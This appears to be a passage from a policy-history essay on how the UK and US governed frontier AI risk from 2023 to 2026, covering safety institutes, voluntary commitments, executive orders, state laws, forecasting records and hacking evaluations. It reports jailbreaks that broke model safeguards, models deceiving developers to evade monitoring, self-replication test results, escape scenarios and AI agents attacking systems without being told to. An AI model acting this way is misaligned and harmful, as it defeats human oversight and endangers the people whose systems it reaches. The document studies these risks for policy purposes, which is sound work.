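This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. When the University of Zurich announced the result, Hoes was careful to say that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. But participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas officials and journalists heard the warnings for months. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, while a minister with one bill to introduce, or the organisers of a summit with eight roundtables on its first day, must leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

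The evidence on institutions is less complete. Philanthropists kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, following a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Legislators also kept working on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

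Crowding out looks most likely in staff time. A government witness told a British parliamentary committee that so much effort had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that "a lot of the dialogue coming from us has been about safety". But the witness wanted equal emphasis on innovation, not on discrimination. The March 2023 white paper had already left bias to existing regulators without any new law, so Britain had no large programme on bias for work on extinction risk to displace.

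The institute at first gave some attention to social harms. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in these harms, alongside Jade Leung from OpenAI. In May 2024 ministers offered up to £8.5 million in research grants that covered risks to society as a whole, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*.

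In February 2025, the government renamed the institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), listed its concerns as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This is the clearest case of a present harm losing its place on an official agenda, and it happened when ministers were talking less about extinction and more about national security. Fraud and child sexual abuse are also present harms, so officials had changed which present harms they prioritised.

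### What the institutes tested and changed

The British institute published its first substantial results in May 2024, just before a second summit, held in Seoul. It had tested five unnamed models. Several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and simple tricks bypassed the safeguards of all five. But none could finish longer, more complex tasks without human oversight, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release, and by December the two institutes had jointly tested one new model from each company.

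By March 2026 the British institute had tested more than 30 models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). It had also released Inspect, free model-testing software that many outside researchers use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, contains the sort of information ministers lacked in 2023. Models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. The institute's experts could still break the safeguards of every system they tested, but this took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

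DSIT's figures measure the institute's activity, not whether it made anyone safer. How companies responded to government testers' findings is better evidence. In 2025 American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weak points in its protections against biological misuse, and some of them led to changes. These fixes improved particular products, though OpenAI's own staff might have found the same faults later.

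The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, came out in January 2025. Its roughly 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, agreed on much of the evidence about current models but disagreed about loss of control. A British minister cited it to Parliament within a month (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The report helped officials separate what researchers knew from what they feared, a distinction largely missing at the start of the 2023 turn.

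Without the 2023 turn, companies would probably still have tested their models, since OpenAI had brought in outside testers for GPT-4 before any summit. The international report almost certainly would not have existed, and neither would two government institutes with early access to models by the end of 2024. After ChatGPT, governments would probably have built some testing capacity within a few years, most likely for cybersecurity, so the 2023 turn may have gained them only a year or two. That gain was still worthwhile because models were improving so quickly.

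A less tangible result was that politicians could now discuss the subject. The writer Calum Chace, a supporter of the summit, thought its legacy was to break a taboo, and that there was "no going back". The US government turned away from the subject in 2025, but the officials who returned to it a year later had institutes and test results to draw on.

### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and say how it would stay below that level. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later.

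According to a 2025 count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. The timing suggests the promise mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before Seoul, so they would have had them anyway. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the two weeks before the Paris summit or as it opened, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

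Publishing a framework doesn't ensure that a company will follow it. Companies wrote these promises themselves and can revise them, and no government could fine a company for breaking one. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report and published the details only weeks later.

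Some critics therefore think the voluntary approach was worse than useless because it reassured people without protecting them. After Bletchley, Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, said that "any effective governance must be backed by legislation" (PoliticsHome, 2024). She hoped the government would include such legislation in the coming King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but the speech contained no general AI bill. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that pre-release testing by the government's AI institute had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

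Dodds was right that the institute cannot protect the public from everything a chatbot does. It mostly tests whether models help with weapons and hacking, and it cannot block a release. Whether it gave false assurance depends on whether ministers would have passed a law without it to point to. Sunak had ruled out early legislation before the institute existed, and his Labour successors promised a law on the most powerful models but then delayed it, partly to stay close to Washington. The institute gave both governments a good answer to critics, but it was probably not why either held back from legislating.

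### Whether the warnings sped up AI

A more serious charge is that the warnings made the danger worse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argued in early 2026 that people who predicted imminent superintelligence wanted to slow AI down but instead gave its developers "essentially free publicity". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also wants much more work on AI safety. He thinks the hype made unreliable companies rich and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to national survival. His main example is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who clashed with Anthropic when Dario Amodei resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. OpenAI then signed a contract with looser conditions. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype.

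AI has since improved faster than Marcus expected, which weakens his claim that the warnings oversold it. But he could still be right that the warnings attracted investors and generals, because an accurate warning about a powerful technology can do that just as well as a false one.

The causal claim best fits the years before 2023, when fear of Google helped motivate OpenAI's founders. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, by interesting many people in it and helping DeepMind find early funding. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but his account is roughly accurate.

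The case is weaker for 2023 itself. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, two months before the pause letter, and Google was already hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. Investors could see that ChatGPT was popular without any warnings about extinction.

One official document gives Marcus some support in the case of governments. Because the reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, the bureau had to justify it on national defence grounds. In its proposed rule, the bureau said the information would help officials decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of the same models the order treated as dangerous. It may have included this reason mostly to satisfy the Act, since the rule also covered safety tests and theft. Still, a government that starts monitoring a technology because it is powerful may well end up wanting more of it.

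If the publicity of 2023 sped up AI development enough to raise the chance of extinction by two in a million, then by the break-even rule the expected harm to Britain alone would exceed what it had spent on the summit and the institute. Nobody can measure a change that small in either direction.

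## The retreat of 2025 and the partial return of 2026

In 2025 the United States dropped the only binding federal duty it had placed on frontier developers, Britain delayed a promised law, and both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. But the institutes kept testing models for hacking and biological dangers, and American states began passing their own laws. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials, President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of new models. By the end of November, Britain's prime minister was warning about loss of control, while Trump had called warnings of extinction a hoax.

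### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, 20 January 2025, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. Republicans had promised to repeal the order in their platform the previous July, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. On 23 January, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever obstructed American dominance in AI.

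Developers no longer had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures or test results, and owners of large computing clusters no longer had to report having them. Other parts of Biden's policy survived. Agencies kept their chief AI officers under new guidance that April. The revocation did not stop the American safety institute from testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because both companies had given it early access under separate voluntary agreements.

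### Vance in Paris

France, which hosted the next international summit in February 2025, replaced "safety" with "action" in its title and widened the agenda to jobs, investment and energy use, so extreme risks had lost their central place before Vice President JD Vance spoke. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also made the regulatory capture argument, advising governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules.

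About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused. Vance had attacked excessive regulation, while British officials complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. Taken at face value, the British objection was that the statement was too weak, but it was also convenient for a government that wanted good relations with Trump. The statement was not binding, so the refusals removed no protection, but they broke up the agreement reached at Bletchley, where American, British and Chinese ministers had accepted the same text.

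### Two renamed institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit closed. Ministers dropped bias from its work and added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute kept testing models for chemical, biological and cyber dangers. It also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. This funding suggests the government still thought the danger was real.

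The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the voluntary agreements with companies and told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new job of examining foreign models, and that September it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

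### The Action Plan and the attempts to block state laws

Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 contains more than 90 proposals, many of them about building data centres faster, exporting American AI and removing regulations. Officials wanted NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But they kept several of Biden's security policies. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, much as Biden had wanted. The plan does not mention extinction, but it proposes research on controlling AI systems because their inner workings are "poorly understood".

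Republican leaders also tried to override state AI laws with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors as well as Democrats objected. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but failed.

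Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his officials considered onerous. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down.

### Britain's postponed bill

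Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that month but listed no AI bill. Ministers then postponed the legislation, first until the summer of 2025 and then for at least another year, after deciding on a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Britain had no such rules to repeal, and the institute continued to rely on companies to give it access voluntarily.

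### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended making companies disclose more. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's revoked order. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

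SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, since it contains no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. But it is more explicit about loss of control than the federal measures of 2023. Companies must report a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

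In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order. Before signing, she negotiated the maximum fines down from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislature had voted for such audits in SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

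### Why governments pulled back

The retreat does not seem to have corrected an error, because Trump revoked the order before any review of whether the danger was smaller than officials had thought. The evidence that followed mostly pointed to greater danger. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July each released a model with stronger protections because they could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon.

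DeepSeek's R1 model was a good reason to replace the compute threshold in Biden's order, but not to abolish the reports. R1 came close to the best American models, and the company's published figures imply that training its base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. This suggested that a compute threshold could miss strong models, as Newsom and others had warned.

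Supporters of the retreat often cited competition with China, and DeepSeek's success made that argument more persuasive. But DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order, and Trump's party had promised to revoke it six months earlier. Biden had also worried about China, and restricted exports of advanced chips to it a year before he signed the order. The rivalry helps explain the tone of Vance's speech and the Action Plan better than it explains why policy changed when it did.

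Industry pressure had mixed results. Investors who wanted fewer rules had allies in the new administration, most obviously David Sacks. They got the federal duty removed, but they lost in the Senate by 98 votes and failed to stop the state laws. Fading public attention explains even less of the retreat, because polls found Americans about as worried about AI in 2025 as in 2023.

A change of president is the simplest explanation for what happened in America. It can't directly explain Britain, where the same government promised the bill and then postponed it. But Trump's election made a British law on American companies politically riskier for ministers, who also wanted economic growth and investment. Both governments kept their tests for weapons and hacking risks, which suggests that they had changed their minds about regulation more than about those dangers.

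### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

In the spring of 2026, officials spent weeks negotiating an order on testing frontier models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a draft under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off while some were still travelling to Washington. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way.

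Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, had called Trump that day, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the plan, but he now feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* adds that Trump had not been keen on the draft either, so the calls may have confirmed a doubt he already had.

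The episode is good evidence of lobbying, but neither the companies nor Trump's party was united. Kahn reports that Steve Bannon was among more than 60 Trump loyalists who had signed a letter that week urging the president to test and approve powerful models before their release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, polled Republican voters and found that 79% wanted government tests before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

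Officials disagreed too. The Commerce Department wanted to keep CAISI in charge of evaluations, while intelligence agencies wanted to run them. After Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the plan to the government's approval of medicines, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. According to Axios, Sacks had won a shorter review period and kept the system voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) puts the review period at 90 days in the draft and 30 in the final version. The cut may be a little smaller than it looks, because the 30 days in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) come before a company shares the model with "other trusted partners", such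 as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get it before the public.

Sacks and an ally on the economic council also obtained a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. Defense One reports that the clause forbids agencies to impose licences, but it leaves open whether another law might authorise them.

### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

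Trump's officials presented the new order as a continuation of his policy. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins its list of achievements with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Yet the new order addresses some of the same issues as Biden's.

| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
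|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Compulsory reports | None; cooperation is voluntary |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data, until officials chose other criteria | Those the National Security Agency (NSA) selects after classified tests of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Information about training, ownership and security, and test results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
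| When | During training or planning | Shortly before release to trusted partners |
| Large computing clusters | Owners report location and capacity | Nothing |
| Dangers to test for | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber; self-replication | Cyber |
| Flaws in software | A trial of AI tools for finding flaws in government systems | A clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, including in critical infrastructure |
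| Synthetic DNA | Screening of orders in federally funded research | Nothing |
| Criminal law | No priority for AI-assisted hacking | Prosecutors give priority to AI-assisted hacking |
| Civil rights, consumers, workers, privacy | About eight pages | Nothing |

Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the June order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach and described Biden's policy as voluntary too. She was right about the direction of the change, but Biden's reporting requirement was mandatory. Trump's order goes further than Biden's in one respect, since officials can examine a model directly instead of reading a company's account of it. It also selects models by capability, which addresses the main objection to compute thresholds. In most other respects it does less, and companies can decline to take part.

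The two orders overlap most on cybersecurity. Both presidents wanted to know whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, and both wanted to use AI to find flaws before attackers did. Biden's order also touched on loss of control, briefly mentioning evasion of human control and self-replication, but Trump's order has no counterpart to either mention.

The similarity between the two orders therefore shows that both governments were concerned with national security, but not that either officially believed AI could cause extinction. Since Trump's officials arrived at pre-release testing while ignoring extinction, the testing in Biden's order is weak evidence that fear of extinction drove his policy. For the same reason, Trump's order doesn't prove that the White House had come to agree with people who had warned of extinction.

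### A voluntary framework that nobody could read

OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). Even before the order, according to Kahn, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which was some reason to doubt that the review was voluntary.

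Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA had a leading role in the tests, and that its deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system, the outcome Sacks had said he feared. Conner also asked whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain because its institute depends on early access to American models.

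Secrecy also strengthened the capture argument. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big companies had seen the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out, and reported that groups on both left and right wanted the framework published. Small developers can't prepare for a review if they can't read its rules. But this advantage for big companies comes from the secrecy, so officials could remove it by publishing the parts of the framework that would not help an attacker.

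### The hoax remark and the White House accord

By mid-September Trump was dismissing warnings that AI could threaten humanity. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for stronger safeguards and thought AI and data centres could become more important to the economy than oil. At the same time, a British minister, Louise Haigh, was preparing to urge governments to listen to experts' concerns.

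On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House to sign a safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei signed but called it only a start, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

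The same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order requiring the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Researchers had long used that term for machines far more capable than people, often when warning about them. Trump rejected the argument that AI posed an extinction risk and used the term to promote the industry. According to Basu, Anthropic, one of the signatories, was less dismissive and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus.

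### Washington in December 2026

Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to decide what should come next. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

The task force's members disagree about oversight. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the task force, feared that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, another member, argued that fixed legislation could become obsolete immediately. He and other officials favor outside audits and reporting to company boards, which they think carry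 serious consequences under securities law. That would give companies a reason to be honest with investors, but it would not stop them from releasing a dangerous model whose risks they had disclosed. By then the Commerce Department, which had fought to keep control of testing, was managing the voluntary reviews and had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

On 3 December the task force agreed on a schedule with the companies that had signed the accord. By the end of the year, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have independent board members meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no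 deadline for finishing their work.

One of these promises is closer to the loss-of-control debate than anything in the June order. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House still treats this as a security problem, but the possible intruder is now the model itself as well as a person using it.

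Members of Congress had proposed much stronger measures by then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect put Trump's current practice into law.

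SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Officials could require people to keep overseeing AI research, which could in practice ban its full automation. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to come into force. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A year earlier, Republican leaders had tried to block such laws altogether. Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

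### London in December 2026

British ministers still disagreed about tone that autumn. On 1 October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, was much more worried by 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee about a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute (2026), and read out its conclusion that, on the current course, AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute said it was highly uncertain. It also told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was no reliable evidence that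 current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham, like Sunak in 2023, said he did not want to alarm anyone. But Sunak had placed loss of control among the most unlikely cases, while the institute treats it in its letter as a possible result of present trends. Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. He had other reasons for concern, including more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

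He proposed four principles as a basis for negotiation. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage the risks. Governments should try to get as much benefit from AI as they can. The principles placed no duty on any company.

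Two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, but he conceded that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November.

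## What each side predicted and what has happened

By December 2026, the people who worried about AI in 2023 had been right about most of the predictions that could be checked. Models improved faster than most forecasters expected and became able to break into company networks without help. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's systems without being told to. People who expected progress to stall were wrong. But some of those who worried also got their dates wrong, and none of this shows directly whether AI could cause human extinction.

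### Predictions specific enough to score

Most of the 2023 warnings and dismissals gave no date. Some statements from 2023 to 2025 were specific enough to check, but they are not a random sample, so the number of correct predictions on each side means little.

Bill Gates, who had signed the extinction statement, told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* in October 2023 that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, though he admitted he might be wrong. So people who took the danger seriously could also expect progress to stall. Yann LeCun argued that small errors accumulate, which implied that language models would keep failing at long tasks.

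OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan drew confident conclusions from this. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sacks as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and Krishnan as saying that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "effectively proven wrong". The disappointment also misled some people who were worried about AI. Most of those interviewed for the article had slightly lengthened their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive, and one of them, Jeffrey Ladish, said "Thank God we have more time."

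In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would be a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. They could have claimed victory after GPT-5, but didn't. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that anyone who had adopted their view because of GPT-5 had probably misunderstood it.

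Among those worried about AI, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon, which would let many more people carry out a large attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with colleagues in April 2025, describes a model with formidable hacking skills that might be able to survive and copy itself by early 2027 if it escaped. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which proved too early. By September that was true at some AI companies but not across the software industry.

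In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to hurried, badly designed rules. Trump's officials expected American AI to advance faster without Biden's policies.

| Date | Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei: AI may supply the missing steps for a biological attack in two to three years | Undecided |
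| October 2023 | Gates: GPT models have probably reached a plateau | Refuted |
| January 2024 | National Cyber Security Centre: more, and more damaging, cyberattacks within two years | Borne out |
| Early 2024 | LeCun: accumulating errors will defeat language models on long tasks | Refuted as a practical limit |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: hurried rules will follow if governments wait more than eighteen months | Half borne out |
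| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Refuted |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: formidable hacking, and perhaps survival outside its developer's control, by early 2027 | Borne out on hacking, undecided on survival |
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will change society at the pace of an ordinary technology | Undecided |
| August 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan: events have proved the warnings wrong | Refuted on capability, undecided on AGI |
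| 2025 | Trump's officials: fewer rules will speed up American AI | Undecided |

### How far off the forecasters were

The 2022 persuasion tournament is a fairer test, because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172 questions, those whose answers had become known. Four of them were about AI's results on standard tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

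| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the results were independent. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

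Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any long-run catastrophe was. The experts' higher estimate of extinction risk is therefore not necessarily the better one. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. They were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they had not underestimated every technology.

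Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. Amodei's forecast about code fits this complaint. The tournament results don't, because the specialists underestimated progress and the generalists underestimated it even more.

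Britain's AI Security Institute has had similar trouble with hacking. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then in a year it grows by a factor of

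2^(12/d)

which is about 2.8 for the earlier estimate and 5.9 for the later one. Newer models, including Anthropic's Mythos, then outran the institute's earlier projections.

### Hacking tests in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had succeeded on any challenge at that level a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

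That network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore declined to say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system and started building harder tests.

The hardest of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that is far better than Mythos's three in ten on an easier network.

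GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the test, which the institute had spent five months building. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both models did original security research, which the institute had not seen before. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

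These results also show that LeCun's calculation does not set a practical limit. A model that couldn't correct its own mistakes would rarely finish a five-hour attack, let alone a dozen in a row.

The test still had gaps because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and, again, nobody was defending the network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a useful check because it includes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. So the evidence shows that the models are improving very fast, but not that they can break into every system.

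People who expected dangerous uses of AI to stay hypothetical were wrong about hacking. Criminals and spies are already using AI for it, even though the technology has not reached the top category. Geo News reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department recently faced AI-assisted attacks.

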